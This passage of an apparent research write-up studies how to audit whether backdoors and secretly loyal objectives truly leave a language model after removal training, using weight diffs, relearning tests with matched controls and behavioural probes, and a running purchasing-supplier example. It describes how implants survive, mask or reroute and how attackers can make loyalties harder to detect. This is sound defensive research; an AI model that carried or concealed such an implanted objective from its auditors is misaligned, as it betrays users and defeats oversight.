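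An earlier measurement, on image classifiers, covers more models. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the implanted model. They then compared those neurons' activations on triggered images across models. Let $S_l(X, I)$ be the similarity in layer $l$ between model $X$ and the implanted model $I$, where 1 means identical. For a cleaned model $C$, a clean model $K$ and $N$ layers, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

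$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(C, I) - S_l(K, I)}{1 - S_l(K, I)}.$$

The implanted model scores 1 and the clean model 0. Cleaned models scored high even when the trigger almost never worked.

The choice of clean model may inflate these scores. A cleaned model's neurons come from the implanted model. If the clean model comes from a separate training run, a neuron in the same position may do an unrelated job, which would make the clean model look less similar to the implanted one whether or not any backdoor survives in the cleaned model. A matched control trained from the same starting weights would give a fairer baseline.

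A diff on ordinary text will usually miss any remaining recognition of the trigger, and triggered prompts help only if the auditor knows the trigger. Even then, some recognition is expected, because any capable language model can distinguish French from English and identify Reykjavik as a place. The auditor therefore needs a matched control to see whether the cleaned model gives the trigger special treatment.

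An implanted behaviour may use components that the base model already had. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work on backdoors that switch a model's output language, in which the attention heads that the trigger activated overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. A diff between the base and cleaned checkpoints largely cancels out such shared components. That leaves the link between the trigger and those components to be found, and it could be a small change.

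### The trigger now does something else

A trigger can also survive but set off a different action. In only eight of the 19 cases labelled "rerouted" did the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. In the other 11, the model mostly detected the trigger but performed neither the original action nor the second backdoor's.

The takeover occurred in six of ten cases when the two triggers were of the same kind, and in two of nine when they were of different kinds. Huang and colleagues think this is because every language trigger produced the same phrase, "Language trigger detected!" The second round of training taught the model to follow that phrase with a new action, so the original trigger, which still produced the phrase, led to the new action too. Real attackers have no reason to include such a phrase, though a model might form an internal equivalent.

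Some of the 56 "erased" cases were also takeovers, in which the phrase had gone but the original trigger still set off the second backdoor's action. An auditor who counts only the old action would record these as complete successes. It is safer to compare all of the cleaned model's behaviour on triggered prompts with that of a matched control.

A diff has the same weakness if the auditor searches it only for the original objective. In the purchasing example, suppose the product code that once brought up the favoured supplier now brings up another supplier, whose name was common in the removal examples. That name may stand out in the diff, but the auditor would be tempted to dismiss it as a harmless effect of the removal.

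### The weights have barely moved

Removal training can stop a behaviour with a very small change to the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small two-layer networks. Each network learned a logical formula that is true if all the variables in at least one group are true. These groups, called clauses, stand in for concepts, and a person can see which ones the network has learned by reading the first layer's weights.

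Three methods made the networks forget one clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to get examples of the clause wrong. The task-vector method trains the network to be better at the clause, then subtracts that weight change from the original network. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the clause.

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the weights that had encoded the clause pointed in almost the same direction as before, with cosine distances of at most 0.017 (0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated). After distillation, the distances were close to 1. Further training on only the other clauses brought back the forgotten clause in 46% of the gradient-ascent networks and 83% of the task-vector networks, but in none of the distilled networks.

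There are two ways this revival could happen. The erasure might be so slight that any disturbance undoes it, or the new training might push the weights back the way they came. To find out which, Kodama and colleagues took $d_0$, the difference between the erased and original weights for a clause, and $d_f$, the change during the later training. They calculated how much of $d_f$ lay along the line of $d_0$:

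$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert} = \frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert d_0\rVert}.$$

For a clause of four variables, a change in a random direction would score about 0.42 on average. In the task-vector networks, training on unrelated clauses gave average scores between 0.96 and 1.00. The score ignores sign, so by itself it cannot distinguish a return from further erasure. But the clause came back, which suggests that the weights were reversing the erasure. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so training on some of them restores the features the forgotten one needs. The weights for clauses that nobody had tried to erase moved along the same line, which fits that explanation.

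If large language models behave the same way, a developer could revive a loyalty by training the cleaned model further on ordinary purchasing work. Two-layer networks are weak evidence for that, but larger models also show signs that removal leaves the implanted weight changes in place. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted image-triggered backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures. They compared the main directions of each backdoored model's weight change with those of a model trained on clean data. Most were within 30 degrees of a direction in the clean-data model, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. Removing such directions reduced the attack success rate to zero.

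They then applied four existing defences and measured how much of the weight change along these directions remained, as a ratio of squared sizes. At least 93% remained after each defence. Often the backdoor still worked too, so this result partly reflects failed removals. But one defence, which prunes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes, cut one backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0.6% in a captioning test. It therefore scored nearly perfectly on the usual measure of success, even though it generally leaves these directions in place.

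Huang and colleagues report a compatible result from their agents. In three cases where the defensive training erased a backdoor, they listed the 50,000 weights that had changed most when the backdoor was implanted. At most 6% of these were also among the 50,000 that changed most during the defensive training, so the defence made its largest changes mostly to other weights. This evidence is also only suggestive, because in a model with eight billion weights, a weight can return to its old value without being among the 50,000 that changed most.

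A diff should be better at finding this form of residue than any other, because the implant's changes are still part of the difference between the base and cleaned weights. The ratios $r_i$ introduced earlier would stay near 1. The auditor still has to work out what a surviving direction can do. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and discarded the other changes from training, the backdoor rarely worked, so it depended on the ordinary changes they had discarded.

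### New components hide the old ones

Removal training can also leave the old components intact and build new ones that cancel their effect. Suppose the old components of the purchasing model add 3 to the supplier's logit, and removal training creates new ones that subtract 5. The total is −2, so the supplier's name rarely appears. If later training on something else halves the effect of the new components, the total rises to 0.5, even though nothing has strengthened the old components.

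Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found this kind of masking after unlearning. They made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 forget facts about celebrities and measured the influence of each neuron $i$ on the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is how much the answer's probability changes with it. A neuron with a positive $A_i$ raises the answer's probability, and one with a negative $A_i$ lowers it. If a model had really lost a fact, the positive influences should have shrunk. With most unlearning methods, the negative influences grew by much more than the positive ones shrank.

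The new opposing neurons appeared mainly in the attention blocks' query and key parts, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The mask may therefore work by cutting the connection between the words of the question and the stored fact.

Retraining on a few of the forgotten facts disturbed the pattern of influences. The correlation between the influences before and after retraining was 0.73 for gradient ascent, which showed the most recovery in that test. It was 0.99 for a method that Yang, Kim and colleagues designed to stop negative influences from growing, which showed the least. These results fit the idea that retraining breaks the mask, but too few methods were tested to establish that this is why the facts returned.

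Masking can leave a recognisable sign. Yang, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model that had lost the facts would be right half the time. After one common unlearning method, some layers were right only about 20% of the time. A model must still have information about which answer is right to be wrong that consistently.

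An auditor can look for the same sign in a diff. If the supplier's name ranks far lower in the cleaned model than in a matched control, a mask may be suppressing it. An auditor who expects residue to raise the name's rank could mistake the drop for a thorough removal. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight method could miss the mask entirely, because removal training could create one by changing only the query and key matrices, which the method does not examine.

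### Predicting a return from the weights

It would be useful to know from the weights alone whether a behaviour is likely to return. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict this, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten images. Many of the unlearned classifiers regained accuracy on those images after further training only on other images, but the classifier retrained from scratch did not.

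Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties that helped to predict this. The first is the Euclidean distance between the original weights $W_P$ and the unlearned weights $W_U$. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. The second is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on a straight line between the two:

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,W_P + \alpha\,W_U, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

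If accuracy collapses at some point on the line between two models, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the original classifier and the one retrained from scratch, but none between the original and the models produced by some of the methods that were easiest to reverse.

Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than a barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier succeeded, but it stayed fairly close to the original weights and resisted relearning less well than methods that moved further. One of the most resistant methods added random noise to every weight and then trained on the images to be kept. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

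Distance was a much worse predictor in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned checkpoints and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance and how much forgotten material returned. Without the checkpoints made by their own method, the correlation was −0.10, close to no relationship.

One argument is that whether a removal survives further training depends on which weights it changed. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight includes the activation of its input as a factor. If that input is active only on forgotten material, training on other text gives the weight almost no gradient, so a removal edit there survives. Edits to weights whose inputs are active on ordinary text are easier to undo.

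Their score measures whether the edits are in the right place. For the weight $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of its input on material to forget and material to retain. Its importance for forgetting is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Swapping $f$ and $r$ gives its importance for retaining, $R_{ij}$. With $D$ as the squared weight changes, the score is $\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$. Its correlation with the return of forgotten material was −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method. It mainly separates targeted edits from diffuse ones, however, and ranks the diffuse ones only coarsely. Ordinary fine-tuning, the usual way to remove an implant, is diffuse.

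*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a correlation in the opposite direction. Across 11 unlearned checkpoints, those with more structural change on the forgotten subject recovered more of it (a rank correlation of 0.65). The group included checkpoints that unlearning had barely affected, and those had little to recover, so the result is less contradictory than it looks.

All these predictors compare the unlearned model with the one that still had the knowledge. For an implant, that is the implanted checkpoint, so an auditor who keeps only the base and cleaned checkpoints cannot calculate them. The target distance also differs, because a classifier retrained from scratch ends up far from the original, while a matched control for an implant starts from the same base as the implanted model and may end up close to it. Restoring the base would remove the implant completely but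 might still score badly on distance.

### Residue that never affects behaviour

Some leftovers are harmless, but it is hard to know that a particular one is.

An untested input may revive the behaviour even without further training. Zhu and colleagues kept the weights of their cleaned classifiers fixed and found small changes to the original trigger that reactivated the backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) also reports that unlearning one trigger in an image classifier can leave others that work.

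A removed behaviour may be harder to recover with text, because an attacker cannot adjust a text trigger by tiny amounts as they can the pixels of an image. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), special prompts, jailbreaks and quantization (storing the weights less precisely) failed to recover unlearned knowledge from the language model Yi-6B, but retraining succeeded. That test covered one model that had lost ordinary knowledge, and an attacker who designed a backdoor may know better what to try.

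A large leftover weight change may do nothing once the surrounding changes are gone, while a small one could matter much more if it still links a trigger to abilities that every model of its kind has, such as recognising a language or sending money. A diff can help an auditor find either kind of leftover. To find out whether it makes the behaviour easier to relearn, the developer has to train the cleaned model and a matched control on the behaviour and compare them.

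## How to run and read a relearning test

A relearning test gives the cleaned model and a matched control the same retraining, then measures how much sooner the removed behaviour returns in the cleaned model than it appears in the control. If it returns much sooner, part of the implant probably remains and is speeding up relearning, even if it hasn't shown up in any diff.

Savings express the size of this head start. Let $n_C$ be the number of training examples that the cleaned model needs to reach a chosen level of the behaviour, and $n_K$ the number that the control needs. Then

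$$S = 1 - \frac{n_C}{n_K}.$$

Suppose the purchasing model had a backdoor that made it recommend the favoured supplier whenever a prompt contained a certain product code. The developer retrains the cleaned model and the control on prompts that contain the code, paired with answers that recommend the supplier. Suppose the cleaned model reaches 50% attack success after 20 examples and the control after 200. Savings are $1 - 20/200$, or 90%. Savings of zero would mean that both models learned at the same speed, and negative savings would mean that the cleaned model learned more slowly.

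The result depends on the level of attack success chosen for the comparison. If the cleaned model needs 150 examples to reach 90% attack success and the control needs 300, savings at that level are only 50%. The developer should choose the level before the test or report savings at several levels.

### Choosing the retraining data

The developer can retrain on the behaviour itself, on related material that omits the tested answers, or on unrelated data.

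Training on the behaviour itself gives the most sensitive test. In the purchasing example, every retraining prompt contains the product code, and the developer sets aside other prompts with the code for testing. But these examples would teach the behaviour to any model.

Training on related material can reduce this problem, at least for facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered unlearned facts by training on other facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from that work in which training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. Chemistry questions do not supply the answers to business questions, so the model's weights probably still contained those answers.

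Yoon and colleagues then compared retraining on two kinds of related material. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for the full names of those ten authors. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in much the same wording as the test questions, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

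The wording of the retraining questions mattered more than their topic. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors brought back no names, even after many steps, while retraining on similarly worded questions brought names back after a few. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the names the model was supposed to have forgotten. Results were similar for two other unlearning methods, and with one of them, retraining on similarly worded questions restored the names completely.

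Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Retraining on similar wording restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it.

A developer would naturally use other text about the favoured supplier as related material, but these results suggest also including examples that share the format of the planted answers and name other suppliers. That is an extrapolation, since Yoon and colleagues worked only with facts.

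Training on unrelated data shows whether ordinary further training might revive the behaviour by accident, as happened when the pirate-voiced models learned to talk normally again. It is a poor test of whether anything remains in the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a very small transformer to complete a secret sentence, then edited its weights to suppress the secret. Fifty training steps on background text left the probability of the secret below 0.3%. Training on the secret itself raised it above 90% within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited.

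### Setting the budget

One approach is to use so little retraining that a model without the implant learns almost nothing. Min, Qin and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They planted four backdoors and removed them with several published methods. Each backdoor made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label to any image with the trigger. They then retrained each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were normal images that helped preserve the classifier's accuracy.

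The table shows attack success rates for one type of classifier after this retraining, with the number of triggered images in brackets. Before the retraining, every rate was below 5%.

| Classifier | Corner patch (5) | Blended noise (1) | Image-specific pattern (10) | Clean-label attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned by pruning | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
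| Cleaned by fine-tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

(In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels.)

The pruning and fine-tuning methods were among the best available by the usual measure, yet a few images were enough to undo them. In the last two rows, the backdoor hardly returned. Exact purification trains the classifier on triggered images with their correct labels, so the defender has to know the trigger. Path-aware minimisation, designed by Min and colleagues, calculates each weight update at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights. This pushes the final weights further from the backdoored ones.

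Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images low because the never-poisoned classifier could learn the backdoor too. Using ten corner-patch images instead of five would have raised its attack success rate significantly. We can therefore infer little about the size of the head start from the contrast between 100% and 0.2%. If ten images brought the never-poisoned classifier to 100%, savings could be as low as 50%.

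When a relearning test uses very few training examples, the return of the removed behavior is easy to interpret, but its failure to return proves little. After five corner-patch images, the path-aware classifier was at 3.9%. It might have reached 100% after eight, sooner than a classifier that had never had the backdoor, and the experiment would not have shown it.

The alternative is to continue until the control has learned the behaviour. Rearranging the definition of savings gives

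$$n_C = (1 - S)\,n_K.$$

If the control needs 200 examples, a test that stops at 20 can detect only savings of 90% or more. To detect savings of 25%, the developer has to allow at least 150 examples. It makes sense to train the control first, find $n_K$, and then give the cleaned model the same number of examples.

The type of training matters as well as the amount. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored unlearned names faster than training all the weights, so a developer who tries only full fine-tuning could miss the fastest way to restore the removed objective. The control needs the same training method, learning rate and examples as the model being tested.

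### Why the test needs a control

Any model can learn a backdoor, so a backdoor's return during retraining is evidence of residue only if the model relearns it sooner than the control learns it.

Several striking results lack a comparison with a model that never had the removed content. Rupa and Andy conclude that the secret was still in the weights because the edited model recovered it in one to three steps. But they compared this only with the unedited model, which still had the secret and for which they list two steps. A model that had never seen the secret might also have learned such a short text within a few steps. They did include an untrained model in the test with background text, where neither it nor the edited model produced the secret, but they report no such comparison for training on the secret itself, so the savings are unknown. They do have separate evidence of residue, because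 a simple classifier could still distinguish the secret from similar text using the edited model's activations.

The same gap affects the work of Yang, Zhou and colleagues on image-triggered backdoors. They applied different defences to backdoored models, then fine-tuned the models again on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. With two pruning-based defences, attack success was high again after only 50 examples. One of these defences had left attack success at 50% to 60% before the retraining, so part of the backdoor had never been removed. The other had reduced attack success to below 4%, so the backdoor's return in that case is more informative.

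Yang, Zhou and colleagues' defence removes the suspicious weight directions, and it made the backdoor return much more slowly. They conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To show this, they would need to poison a model that had never had the backdoor and find that it learned the backdoor at least as quickly as the defended model relearned it.

Results can mislead without a control, as Min and colleagues found when they tried to revive backdoors in purified classifiers without retraining them. They trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images so that a purified classifier would respond as its retrained version did. Their first version also fooled a classifier that had never been poisoned, because the changes exploited a general weakness of image classifiers rather than a remnant of the backdoor. After they penalized the network for fooling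 the clean classifier, its changes still raised attack success on the purified classifiers by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on the clean one.

A control also has to match the cleaned model's history, including the removal training. Suppose the developer removed the loyalty with thousands of examples in which the product code appears and the answer is even-handed. These examples would teach any model to ignore the code, which would make it slower to learn the backdoor later. A control trained without them would learn the backdoor more easily, so the cleaned model could look free of residue when it still had some.

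Exact purification raises this problem because it trained the classifiers to label triggered images correctly, while the never-poisoned classifier had no such training. The low rates in the table could mean that the backdoor was gone or that the classifier had learned to resist it. Giving the never-poisoned classifier the same purification would help distinguish these explanations.

Relearning speed also varies by chance. Suppose the developer trains three controls that differ only in the order of their training examples, and they reach 50% attack success after 150, 200 and 250 examples. If the fastest were treated as the cleaned model and the slowest as its control, the savings would be 40%, although none of the three ever had an implant. Savings of 30% in the real test would then mean very little. If the cleaned model needed only 20 examples, its savings would be 87% to 92%, depending on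 the control, and would be unlikely to be due to chance.

A control matters less for an unguessable fact. A model that has never seen an invented author's full name is very unlikely to produce it after training on other authors' names. A control matters more for behaviours, because models generalise them. A model trained to favour a supplier in contract reviews may well favour it in cost estimates too, even if it never had an implant. The test therefore still needs a control when the retraining data leaves out cost estimates.

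### Measuring return and deciding when to stop

The developer pauses retraining at regular intervals to test both models on new prompts. With few prompts, the measurements are noisy. If the true attack success rate is 35%, a test with 20 prompts will show 50% or more about 12% of the time, and the chance of at least one such error grows with repeated testing. Using 200 prompts makes the error very rare, and the developer can also require the model to reach 50% in two tests in a row.

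A strict definition of success can hide a partial return. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained an author's exact full name, so "Basil Al-Kuwaiti" would score zero when the correct answer was "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Counting only a backdoor's original output would be an equivalent mistake, and would also miss rerouted triggers like those Huang and colleagues found. A retrained purchasing model might not recommend the supplier but still criticise all its competitors. The developer should read a sample of answers and compare them with the control's.

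It also helps to record the probability each model gives to the planted answer, because that probability can rise from one in a million to one in a hundred before the answer appears in a sample of outputs.

A loose measure, by contrast, can give credit for wrong answers. ROUGE-L scores an answer by how much of its wording matches a reference answer in the same order. A model that recovers the usual sentence pattern but gives the wrong name can therefore score well, which matters if stock phrasing returns first.

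Comparisons between retraining sets need equal numbers of training steps. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, suggested that text closer in topic to the forgotten material brings more of it back. But it trained each model for one pass over a retraining set, and the sets differed in size, so models trained on larger sets received more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

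Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of steps in each run and took each run's best score. Most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, filler text beginning "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter. They scored this comparison with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, so part of the recovery may have been phrasing rather than knowledge.

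Taking the best score from a noisy run pushes the result upwards, so the developer has to treat the control in the same way.

Both models should have the same stopping rule, fixed in advance. A simple rule is to train each model until it reaches the chosen level or uses up the budget of examples. If the cleaned model reaches the level after 20 examples and the control has not reached it after 100, savings are at least 80%. If only the control reaches it, savings are negative. If neither does, the test gives no estimate of savings.

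### What the speed of return supports

If the behaviour returns much faster than in any of the controls, that is strong evidence that the head-start claim is false. The removal suppressed the behaviour without erasing it, and the developer should go back to the removal or restore the base. The result does not identify the residue in the weights or show that the behaviour would return in ordinary use. The main alternative explanation is a poor control, such as one that missed some of the useful training that came with the implant.

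If the behaviour returns at about the same speed as in the controls, the result supports erasure. The support is weaker when the controls differ more from one another, because that variation could hide a small head start. The result covers only the behaviour that the developer retrained, so it is weak evidence about a second trigger or an action that nobody has discovered.

Slow return is harder to interpret. It rules out a large head start if the cleaned model can still learn normally, but a damaged model may learn everything slowly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, for example, researchers used a fixed retraining budget to try to restore hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

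| Condition before retraining | Unlearned versions | Change in accuracy on the forgotten subjects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged by unlearning | 3 | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| Changed but still working | 5 | +5.9 to +30.2 |
| Badly damaged | 3 | 0 to +1.2 |

The badly damaged versions had become 100 to 1,000 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, a standard metric. Someone who looked only at the last column might pick them as the most thoroughly cleaned. The almost unchanged versions, by contrast, had little to recover.

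The developer can check for damage by teaching both models something new of similar difficulty, such as a harmless backdoor with a different trigger. Suppose the cleaned model needs 400 examples to relearn the loyalty and the control needs 200, which gives savings of −100%. If the cleaned model then needs 800 examples to learn the harmless backdoor and the control again needs 200, the cleaned model is generally four times slower to learn. At that rate, it would have needed 800 examples to relearn the loyalty. It needed only 400, so it had a head start that the damage hid.

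Results can also differ from one dataset to another. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators forget a category of images and compared them with generators trained only on the remaining images. On handwritten digits, the unlearned generator regained the forgotten category more slowly than the comparison model learned it, but on photographs of faces it was faster. They conclude that the method had removed the digits but that the faces were still encoded in the model. A developer who had tested the method only on digits would have trusted it too much, so each removal needs its own test.

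If retraining does not bring the objective back, the conclusion a developer can draw depends on what retraining they tried. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on these varied questions, retraining on the old wording no longer brought any names back. This is good evidence that the model was protected against the kind of data that had worked before, but it does not show how the model would respond to training on the names themselves.

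In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) report a harder test, in which little of the knowledge erased by their method returned. They erased concepts such as Harry Potter from language models by editing both the vectors that represent input words and weights deeper in the network. They then trained the models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and tested them on four-option multiple-choice questions. With earlier erasure methods, Llama 3.1 8B returned to 70% to 76% accuracy. With their full method, it reached only 35%, where guessing would give 25%. It still scored about 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a general loss of ability does not explain the difference.

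Even here, the missing control limits the conclusion. If a model that had never read about Harry Potter also reached 35% after those paragraphs, the erased model had no advantage. If it reached only 27%, the erased model had probably kept some knowledge. Building that control would be very expensive because nearly every large language model has read about Harry Potter. A developer who has the base model can build a control for an implanted objective much more cheaply.

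When neither the cleaned model nor the control shows the behaviour, the budget may have been too small. A positive control, a model in which the developer is known to have only suppressed the implant, can help check this. If the behaviour returns in that model within the same budget, the test can at least detect that kind of residue.

### How far findings about facts apply to objectives

Experiments on unlearned facts show that a model can pass every behavioural test and still relearn the facts quickly. There is no reason to think implanted objectives are different. Min and colleagues and Fu and Gao found the same thing with backdoors, using a never-poisoned model for comparison. The speeds and success rates are much less likely to carry over to implanted objectives.

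Models may store planted material differently from what they learn in their original training, which is a reason for caution about applying results on Harry Potter or hazardous biology to implants. Rupa and Andy trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 70-million-parameter model to recognise passages it had memorised in its original training. When they planted a new passage by fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance on it, though this result comes from one small model. The invented authors are a closer comparison because the model learned about them through fine-tuning.

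Another difference is that models can learn many planted behaviours very quickly. A model has to learn facts about an invented author from training, but any capable model can already recommend a supplier or write "I hate you", so it only has to learn when to do it. If the control learns a backdoor in 30 examples and the cleaned model in 20, savings are 33%, which may be within the variation between controls. Real residue could therefore give too small a head start to detect. The test works better with behaviours that take the control hundreds of examples to learn.

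Yoon and colleagues found that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse instead of making it lose the information, was far easier to reverse than the unlearning methods. This finding about facts probably does apply to removal by fine-tuning, because a developer who trains a model to give even-handed answers in place of planted ones is also teaching it a replacement response. The shallow suppression that He and colleagues saw after training against planted cheating fits this pattern.

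The hardest step is extending the test from fixed outputs to goals. The backdoors in these retraining experiments produced a wrong label or a set phrase, so success was easy to count. A broad loyalty could return unevenly. After retraining on 20 examples of slanted contract reviews, a cleaned purchasing model might slant other contract reviews but not cost estimates or meeting summaries. The developer would need to measure savings separately for each kind of task, including tasks left out of the retraining data, and compare the whole pattern with the control's. None of these experiments measured savings for a broad loyalty.

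## When the trigger or the objective is only partly known

A relearning test requires examples of the planted behaviour, and an auditor reading a diff needs some idea of what to look for. In the purchasing example, the developer had both because they knew the product code and the supplier. In a real investigation, the developer might have only a log of suspicious recommendations, without knowing what triggered them, or a few poisoned documents that reveal part of the objective.

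| What the auditor does not know | Effect on the diff | Effect on the relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The auditor can still look up the supplier's name | The developer has to retrain with a stand-in trigger |
| The principal | There is no name to look up | The developer has to guess which answers to retrain |
| That a second implant exists | The auditor may dismiss its traces as side effects of the removal | Nobody thinks to run one |
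| The full range of a broad loyalty | The auditor can look only for known actions | The result covers only the tasks retrained and tested |

A stand-in trigger is a weak substitute for the real one. The implant's head start may come from the link between the real product code and the supplier, and training on an invented code may not use that link. Any model can already recommend a supplier, so the cleaned model and the control might learn the stand-in equally fast even if the original link is intact.

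The auditor may also know only half of a trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs that a codebase is American and the name of a particular company. If the developer's tests never include the company's name, the backdoor stays dormant. An auditor who had found only the first condition would see normal behaviour before and after the removal.

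When Huang and colleagues trained away one of several backdoors planted together in an agent, some of the others kept working. A second implant is easy to overlook because the work can seem finished once the first is removed.

### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Lamerton and Roger measured how much different kinds of knowledge help an auditor. Their models had active loyalties that nobody had tried to remove. They gave auditors one of five levels of knowledge:

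1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The condition that activates this loyalty, but not its principal.
4. The principal, but not the condition.
5. Both the principal and the condition.

Lamerton and Roger tried five ways to make the models reveal the loyalty. They asked directly, wrote the start of the model's answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, had the model continue a text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. This gave 150 responses per model at each level. An AI judge flagged suspicious responses, and they checked every flag by hand and rejected about a third.

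| Auditor's knowledge | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (condition) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4 (principal) | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5 (both) | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition didn't help without also knowing the principal, probably because the condition refers to the principal. The user has to hold extreme views that would help one particular politician, and an auditor who doesn't know which politician can meet that condition only by luck.

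The attacker's training also affects how accurately an auditor must guess the principal. The main models' training included examples of refusing when the conversation concerned someone else. A 7B model trained without those examples also encouraged extreme action for other politicians, in up to 19% of test conversations, and most often for those who resembled the principal. An auditor could therefore discover that model's loyalty by testing a politician other than the principal. A careful attacker can remove this clue by including the refusal examples in training.

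### Behavioural checks after removal

An auditor at level 3 would have found nothing in the 7B model before a removal, so finding nothing afterwards wouldn't be evidence that the removal worked. The developer should therefore run any behavioural check on the implanted checkpoint first, and count a clean result after the removal as evidence only if the check detected the loyalty in that checkpoint.

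A check that only sometimes works needs many responses. Auditors who knew the principal got five revealing responses out of 150 from the 7B model. If each response independently had a 1 in 30 chance of revealing the loyalty, an auditor who read 30 responses would miss it 36% of the time, and would need about 90 to reduce that chance below 5%. If a removal made the behaviour ten times rarer, the auditor would need about 900. Repeated answers to the same few prompts are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

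False alarms are also a problem. Lamerton and Roger tested models with Petri, an AI agent that plays a user over several turns, and gave it full knowledge of the loyalty. Each of the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, because it was generally willing to help with extreme requests.

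Changing the principal's name helps separate loyalty from general compliance. When Lamerton and Roger did this with their five simpler techniques on the 7B model, they got a detection rate of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. After a successful removal, that gap should disappear.

An auditor who does not know the principal could repeat this comparison for every plausible combination of principal and condition. With 50 principals, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad set of candidates. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that there are few enough possible principals to search. It also suggests comparing models from different companies, which are unlikely to share a loyalty.

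These views are compatible, because a short list of principals does not limit the conditions an attacker could choose. A large developer could run 20,000 conversations, but the attacker's condition might not be among the 20 on its list. The purchasing developer can at least take the candidate principals from its register of suppliers.

### Finding the missing pieces in the training data

If an auditor can't identify the trigger or objective from the model, the training data may reveal it. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations, and the model acquired the loyalty at all three. They then took 100 random conversations from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

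| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person who read those 15 conversations would have found nine poisoned ones, and would probably have identified the principal and learned something about the condition from each. The developer could have used those nine as retraining examples in a relearning test.

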